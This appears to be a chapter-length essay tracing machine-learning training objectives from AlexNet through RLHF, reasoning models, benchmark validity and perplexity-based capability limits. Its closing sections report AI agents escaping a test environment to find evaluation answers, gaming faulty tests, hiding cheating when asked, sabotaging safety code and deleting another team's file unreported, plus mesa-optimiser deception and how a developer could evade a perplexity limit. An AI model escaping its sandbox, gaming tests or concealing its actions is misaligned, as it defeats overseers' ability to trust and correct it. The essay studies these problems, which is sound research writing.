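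The loss was −log p(correct category), the log loss again. Its slope with respect to a category's score is the probability the network gives that category, minus 1 if that category is correct. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a leopard a probability of 0.3 for "leopard", 0.5 for "jaguar" and 0.2 for everything else. The slopes are then −0.7 for the leopard score and 0.5 for the jaguar score. Backpropagation uses these to calculate slopes for the weights in all eight layers, back to the filters applied to small squares of the image. A training step therefore adjusts even the earliest filters to raise this photograph's leopard score and lower its jaguar score, although nobody has specified which spots or colours matter.

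After training, many filters in the first layer responded to edges at particular angles, much as SIFT does, and others responded to colours. Training the classifier to reduce its loss had also produced the features. In the 1960s, Munson had called features the greatest problem in pattern recognition.

Learned features accounted for only part of the lead. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, while a single network's error rate was about 18%. The team also needed two graphics processors running for almost a week, and more labelled photographs than earlier researchers had.

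### Software 2.0

The person in the table was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 of the photographs. By 2017 he was head of AI at Tesla, and his essay "Software 2.0" described neural networks as a new way to write software. In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, people specify the desired behaviour, usually with a set of examples, and choose the rough structure of a network. An optimisation procedure then searches for parameters that produce the behaviour.

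Karpathy argued that for many practical problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing the program. Programmers would then spend their time collecting, cleaning and labelling data. He also pointed out that a network mostly repeats one operation, multiplying large tables of numbers, so engineers can build chips for that operation and know in advance how long the network will take to run.

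He acknowledged that people might have to choose between a model they understand that is right 90% of the time and one they don't understand that is right 99% of the time. Google's search engineers had faced a similar choice and kept their hand-made formula, partly because they could trace its faults.

### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a more general conclusion in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He described a pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the task into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it, by searching or learning, overtakes the system with built-in knowledge.

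The history of speech recognition fits this account well, but chess fits it less well because Deep Blue combined enormous search with features that people had mostly tuned by hand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that convolutional networks, the most celebrated example of learning in vision, contain human knowledge. Their designers knew that an object remains the same when it moves across the picture, and built this in by using the same weights everywhere. Brooks thought that people had moved their ingenuity from designing features to designing networks, and that this work should be counted in what a method requires. He added that networks need far more examples than a child does, and that neither cheaper computing nor unlimited energy is guaranteed.

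In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues at Google built an image classifier that cut each picture into squares and had to learn most of what convolution builds in. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs alone, but better when they first trained both kinds on 300 million photographs. The results support both Brooks's view that built-in knowledge is useful, since it saved examples, and Sutton's view that enough data and computing can replace it, though here that took more than 200 times as many photographs.

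### Did benchmarks create a monoculture?

Bernard Koch and David Peterson, who study the sociology of science, offer another explanation for the dominance of neural networks. In a 2024 paper, "From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture", they trace it to the shared tests that the US government introduced in the 1980s. These tests defined progress as higher predictive accuracy on a fixed dataset, which made it easy to tell who was ahead and let newcomers contribute without first agreeing on a theory. But accuracy scores don't measure how easy a model is to explain or how much energy it uses. Koch and Peterson argue that once larger networks reliably raised the scores, researchers therefore had little reason to explore alternatives.

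Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, show how quickly researchers' incentives changed. They followed more than 5,000 scientists active at leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. After 2012 these venues increasingly favoured deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, over older statistical methods. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but had less citation impact. Previously successful scientists were slower to change.

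Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications and also concluded that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development. They found that competition often leads people to put top scores ahead of wider social concerns. They had selected publications that criticise benchmarks, so their review describes the objections but does not show how common the problems are.

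Benchmarks alone cannot explain why neural networks won. By 2012 researchers had used shared tests for about 25 years, and for much of that time support vector machines and other methods scored better on them. Bao and colleagues write that many researchers considered deep networks impractical and theoretically inelegant. A public score helped AlexNet's builders overcome this prejudice. The monoculture argument is stronger for the years afterwards, when bigger networks earned higher scores of the same kind, but nobody can observe what researchers would have found under a different system.

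### Text that supplies its own labels

AlexNet needed photographs that people had labelled. A language model needs no such labelling, because its task is to predict the next word and the text already contains the answer. The sentence "the talks failed on Monday" gives four training examples. The probabilities here are invented:

| Input | Label | Probability the model gave the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
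| the | talks | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| the talks | failed | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the talks failed | on | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the talks failed on | Monday | 0.10 | 2.30 |

This is supervised classification with every word in the vocabulary as a category. For a text of T words, the average loss is

L = −(1/T) × sum over positions t of log P(word t | words 1 to t − 1)

which is the same cross-entropy that AlexNet minimised. In the example it is 2.88, a perplexity of about 18. (Researchers often call this self-supervised learning because nobody adds labels. Modern systems also use tokens, which can be parts of words.)

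IBM's trigram model of the 1970s also predicted the next word, but it used only the two previous words. Since 2017 most language models have been transformers, networks that use all the earlier words in a passage and learn how much weight to give each one.

Predicting some words requires knowledge or skill. A model needs to have stored a fact to give a high probability to the right word after "the capital of Australia is", and it needs some way of doing arithmetic to predict the end of a worked calculation. Text on the web also includes questions with answers, articles with summaries and sentences with translations. One loss can therefore train many abilities that researchers had previously built separate systems for.

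### GPT-3

OpenAI tested this idea on a large scale in 2020 with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. To give it a task, researchers wrote an instruction or a few solved examples at the start of its input, and the model continued the text. Its parameters did not change. Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI reported the results in the table, which compares GPT-3 with the best systems trained for each task.

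| Task | GPT-3 with a few examples | Best task-specific system |
|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Trivia questions without supplied documents | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

Brown and his colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best existing result for French to English, so GPT-3's lead there may not be real. Its weaker translation into French is less surprising, because about 93% of its training text was in English. On the question about word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. But a single model could attempt all these tasks without having been trained to optimise any of their scores.

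Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the general loss fell smoothly as models, data and computing grew together, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computing. A company could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

The loss predicted particular abilities less well. In OpenAI's test, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time and five-digit numbers 9% of the time. Sums make up such a small part of ordinary text that a model can get many of them wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

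A low loss also means imitating the mistakes in the training text. If 60% of the passages that follow a certain question give the same wrong answer, the ideal predictor gives that answer a probability of 60%. A question in the training text may also be followed by more questions, as in an exam paper. People who used GPT-3 wanted correct and helpful answers, which the training objective did not measure.

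### Training on preferences

A helpful answer is hard to define with a formula, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is also hard to score with a formula.

For language models, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. If a person preferred answer A to answer B for the same request, the loss is

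−log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Microsoft's RankNet used this loss to rank web pages. If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.2, the model gives a 73% probability that people prefer A, and the loss is 0.31. Both numbers depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

So far this is supervised learning, with the person's choice as the label. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get high rewards. To keep it close to the original model, they usually subtract a penalty and maximise the average of

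r(answer) − β × log [P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the old model from the new one. With β = 0.2, an answer whose probability rises from 1% to 10% gets a penalty of 0.46, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward is high enough to offset it.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3, after supervised training on answers that contractors had written. People preferred the output of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The smaller model was better at following instructions, even though the larger one was better at predicting text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released later that year, used a similar method.

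### Rewards from tests and proofs

A reward model can only estimate what people would prefer, but for some tasks a program can check the result directly. It can run unit tests on code, compare the answer to a maths problem with the known one, or pass a proof to a checker such as Lean. Unit tests cover only some inputs, so a faulty program may pass them. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, though people still have to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they meant.

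Training on such rewards differs from supervised learning in what it averages over. If D is the source of the examples, the two objectives are:

- supervised learning: minimise the average of loss(f(x), y), where D supplies both x and y;
- reinforcement learning: maximise the average of reward(x, y), where D supplies x but the system produces y.

As the parameters change, the system produces different outputs, so its training data change too. The guarantees of Vapnik and others for independent examples from a fixed source therefore do not carry over directly. Nor does the system receive a correct output to copy. A common method makes several attempts at each problem and changes the parameters according to

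step size × (reward − average reward) × slope of log P(attempt)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to write a program and two pass the tests. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives each successful attempt a weight of 0.75, which makes it more probable, and each failed one a weight of −0.25, which makes it less probable. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all eight about 92% of the time. Developers therefore usually start with a model that has already learned from text and sometimes succeeds.

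Supervised training on a 2,000-token solution provides a correct label for every token. A test result provides one number for the whole attempt and does not show which token caused a failure. But a model trained on scores like this can discover solutions that nobody has written down, as AlphaZero did in chess.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained mainly by checking the model's answers to maths and programming problems and rewarding the correct ones. DeepSeek avoided using a learned reward model because of the risk of reward hacking. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning before answering, although nobody had given it examples to follow.

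### Is progress fastest where answers can be checked?

By late 2024 OpenAI had also released a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures of progress. Those three measures focus on programming and mathematics.

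The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though it also consists of programming problems that a computer scores. Automatic checking therefore does not guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, but Epoch AI also had little data from before reasoning models. None of the four measures focuses on tasks that are hard to check, so the study cannot show that progress on those tasks was slower.

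METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures. If t is the human time in minutes, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

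The time horizon is the task length t at which the system succeeds half the time. With a = 3 and b = 0.5, it is 64 minutes. The same system would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

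The doubling time is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

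METR also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, but that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" Tasks Won't Stop AI Progress*, argues that people mistake AI's weaker performance on such tasks for slower improvement. On a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' ratings have steadily moved closer to experts' ratings, and he expects them to match in 2028 if the trend continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, one model completed none in March 2026, and a newer one completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that progress may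 be slower in choosing research directions, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

His examples show that AI can improve quickly at work involving judgement. But plotting a trend requires a score, for instance one based on expert ratings, so the evidence leaves out tasks that nobody knows how to score. Those tasks are also the hardest to train on.

Real work is often less clearly defined than a benchmark, too. OpenAI estimated how often its agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, completed its own researchers' tasks without help in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

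| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded at monitoring training runs in 79% of cases, but at writing the code that runs finished models for users in only 25%. Engineers can test such code automatically, so ease of checking does not fully explain the differences.

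Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmarks as when observed internally by OpenAI. For Google, the ratio is 41. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since the benchmark figures are estimates based on a different index. Even so, a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks would not mean a model can reliably replace a day of an employee's work.

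Models are clearly better at tasks with checkable answers, and they have improved at these extremely fast. It is much less certain whether they are improving more slowly at other tasks, because the few measures of those tasks are new and give conflicting estimates of how far behind models are.

### Trained systems that write programs

Programming suits both kinds of training because the web contains vast amounts of code to predict and a computer can run whatever a model writes. Trained systems now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production software, up from a few percent in February 2025. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were delivering about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. EconoTimes'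 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 50% in the autumn of 2025 to 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the results.

These shares measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates more and more of AI development to its models but does not yet have a system that can design its own successor without people.

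Much of this code is what Karpathy called Software 1.0, explicit instructions that a programmer can read, test and correct line by line. Engineers once had to either write such instructions themselves or train a network whose parameters they could not read. Now they can train a network and have it write the instructions.

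## 2019 to 2026: what a high score shows about the trained system

Engineers can read the programs that a trained model writes, but they still judge the model itself mainly by its scores. A score summarises how a system performed on particular test cases. People often conclude much more from it, for instance that the system will do equally well on new cases, that it is intelligent, or even that it wants a high score.

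### A second ImageNet test

By 2018 researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and might gradually have adapted their systems to those photographs. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period and paying online workers to check the labels. The table shows how often some existing classifiers were right with their first guess.

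| Classifier | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method from before AlexNet | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every classifier did much worse, but their order hardly changed. AlexNet, for example, ranked 64th on both tests. A straight line describes the relationship well:

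new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

So when one classifier led another by a point on the old photographs, it typically led by slightly more on the new ones.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs it would rarely change a result by more than one point. Overfitting to the old test set is also unlikely, because the newest classifiers generally lost slightly less than AlexNet. Overfitting should have made them lose the most, since they came from the most years of tuning on the same photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. The classifiers got almost exactly their original scores when tested on only the easiest of the photographs collected.

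In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT found a reason why the photographs were harder than intended. The 2019 team had matched the two test sets by the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the right object. With only about ten workers per photograph, some unclear photographs got a high share by luck, and the team selected them. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained drop from about 12 points to about 4. An accuracy of 83% therefore depends heavily on how people chose the photographs, but which of two classifiers is better depends on it much less.

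### From a score to an ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet to work out which further assumptions a broader conclusion requires. They borrow the method from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify inferring a trait such as general ability from test answers.

| Conclusion | What must also be true | Evidence for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier does as well on new photographs from the same source | The test photographs are independent of the classifier, come from one source and are numerous | Fairly good, apart from years of reuse |
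| It does as well on other image datasets | Scores stay similar when the data, categories or metric change | Good for rankings, poor for the scores themselves |
| It is this good at classifying images in general | The categories, photographs and metric represent the whole task | Mixed |

The evidence for the last conclusion is mixed, partly because about 20% of the photographs have more than one plausible label but ImageNet accepts only one. The contest allowed five guesses to make up for this. But if the label is "miniature schnauzer", a system then gets full credit for guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign behind the dog.

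Treating a low score as a limit of the task itself also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. The best score for school grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Some researchers took this as a sign that life outcomes are unpredictable. That conclusion assumes that the survey left out nothing important and covered enough families for the models to learn from, and either assumption may be wrong.

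### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" that even a reliable score on a task measures only skill. People can make a system as skilled as they like at a fixed task by programming in enough knowledge or supplying enough examples. Deep Blue played chess well because of its engineers' knowledge and its fast search, but neither enabled it to learn draughts.

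Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full definition uses the lengths of computer programs, but its core is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of the new cases / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty here means how much the cases differ from those the system has already seen. If two systems learn to solve a new kind of puzzle equally well, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000, their scores are the same but the first is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, by contrast, measures success across many environments without subtracting anything for the knowledge a system starts with.

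To test his idea, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has a different rule, so memorising solutions should help little.

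GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles when given them directly. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% of a partly secret test set, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The leading models at first scored a few percent on it, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

These results refute the idea that trained networks can only repeat patterns they have memorised. They don't settle how intelligent the models are by Chollet's definition, because OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training and nobody has a good way to measure how much a language model has learned from the web. Using a lot of computing also raises scores, and his formula doesn't account for it, so the organisers began to report the cost per puzzle next to the score.

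A third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. It measures efficiency more directly by comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. Leading models scored below 1% at release, but progress on ARC-AGI-2 was rapid, so these low scores may not last.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a score to decide how far AI development should go. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To measure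 capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, the measure of text prediction that IBM invented for speech recognition, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. The measure would apply before post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. He also published the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

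*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models on test data from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the recent rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A lower loss may predict a more capable model without indicating what the model will be able to do.

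Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence was OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

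| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The last column is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing, to place models and benchmarks on one scale.

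GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well but differ by 22 points on the index, because reinforcement learning improved the later models without changing the loss much. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss implies a minimum level of ability but no maximum. A limit on loss alone could also lead developers to train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

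Losses are also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. If two models both have a total loss of 12 on a passage, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy. But each company also uses its own test data, so only the shapes of the published curves are comparable.

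A developer could also evade the limit. A company close to it would have a reason to raise its model's perplexity, which speech researchers had wanted to keep low. Suppose a model correctly gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average loss of 0.64. If the developer flattens these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the loss rises to 0.73. The most likely word is still the same, and the developer can reverse the change with a simple formula whenever it uses the model. An outside auditor with full access would catch this, but subtler changes might be harder to find.

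Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, the capability index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all progress in that time came from post-training.

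Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so these objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. Kaplan would instead score finished models on a capability index, test whether they can evade the systems that monitor them, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. His plan fits the evidence better, but it relies on more measures that people could dispute. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

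### Objectives that training can produce

The index and the loss describe what a model can do, but they don't show whether it has a goal or what that goal is. A spam filter that computes one weighted sum has no goal, but a large network might learn to compare possible actions and choose the one that best serves some objective.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and distinguished its objective from the objective function used to train it. Training keeps whatever parameters produce good scores, so it cannot separate two objectives that lead to the same behaviour on every training example.

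Suppose people train a robot to keep a floor clean, but it learns to collect as much dust as possible. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour in a dusty room, but in a clean room with a potted plant, the robot might vacuum up the soil. Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot had a similar fault because people had scored it on the wrong thing. This robot learned the wrong objective even though its score was right.

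Hubinger and his colleagues were most concerned about a system that behaves well in training for strategic reasons. They said such a system must have an objective that extends beyond the current training step, be able to predict that training would change it if it scored badly, and expect this threat to end at some point. It would then have a reason to score well until training was over. Nobody could distinguish it from a system with the intended objective by scores alone.

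### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a trained agent can competently do the wrong thing. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem.

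Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar case in the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow another player that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new player too, although it lost reward by doing so.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The spam filters that gave different weights to "free" and red text had a similar problem, since training could not separate two features that always appeared together. But the experiments do not prove that the agents had goals. The rule "run to the right and jump when something is in the way" is enough to explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, without any internal representation of the end of the level.

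Looking inside a network can provide better evidence. In 2023 a group that included Alexander Turner studied an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The group found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could often steer the agent towards a place they chose by changing a single value there. The network represented a target, though it had no single, fixed goal.

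### Turner's argument about reward

Neither the CoinRun agent nor the one that followed the wrong player acted as if it were maximising its reward. Turner gave a general reason to expect this in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward to set how much more or less likely the model becomes to repeat an attempt. The reward need not be among the model's inputs, and the model may never represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the successful attempt. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, that computation is probably about rubbish and bins. A robot that has never tampered with its reward counter has never been rewarded for tampering, so training has not strengthened that behaviour.

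So a system can become very good at earning reward without aiming for it. A system could still aim for reward, though. Language models are trained on text that describes training, tests and graders, and if working out what the grader will accept leads to higher rewards, training will strengthen that reasoning too.

Imperfect tests make this more likely. Suppose a model writes two programs that both pass the tests. One solves the problem, and the other recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without calculating anything. Both get the same reward, so training reinforces them equally.

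### Cheating in 2026

Current models cheat on tests, sometimes in serious ways. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. That same month, Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

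Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what makes agents cheat by giving them programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Writing code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 33% of agents in teams did so in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

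Vaid traced the cheating to one sentence that only the teams had received, which said their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Teammates made the problem worse: among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

The first result suggests that the agents use information about what will count as success, and do not just blindly change code until the tests pass. But Vaid also found that seeing a teammate's cheat rejected did little to stop agents from cheating, whereas an agent that cared only about acceptance should have avoided a method that had just failed. Imitation probably explains part of the behaviour. The experiments also took place after training, so the word "accepted" in a file did not act as a reward that would change the agent's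 parameters.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
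| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between the first two models, but not for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This may have been carelessness rather than deception.

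The range of results shows that frequent cheating is not inevitable in models of this kind, but not what the models that cheat less are trying to do. A model may avoid cheating because training has made it care about the task, because it has learned that people punish cheating, or because it recognises the test.

We learn more from experiments that change the training than from counting how often models cheat. In 2025 Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. A badly chosen reward can therefore do damage well beyond the task. But when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, while most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same both times, so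 the score alone did not determine what the models learned. This supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward on a system depends on what else is happening when the reward is given.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, whose work on learning from human preferences helped to make ChatGPT possible, warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If more capable models can deceive their graders more often, training will reinforce deception where people are least able to notice it.

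The best general reply to such warnings is an older essay, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024). In it, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because so many hidden goals are compatible with good behaviour. By the same reasoning, they wrote, neural networks should always overfit, since most functions that fit the training examples are wrong about new ones. In practice, networks usually generalise well. The number of possible bad goals is therefore weak evidence of which goals training will produce.

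This is a good answer to the claim that training picks a goal more or less at random, but it only partly answers Christiano. He worries that the rewards themselves favour gaming the grader, in which case a network that generalises well would learn to game it. Gray Swan's results are a more direct reply, because they suggest that developers can make cheating rare in some of the most capable agents available. Turner's argument also leaves a large gap between gaming a test and seeking power.

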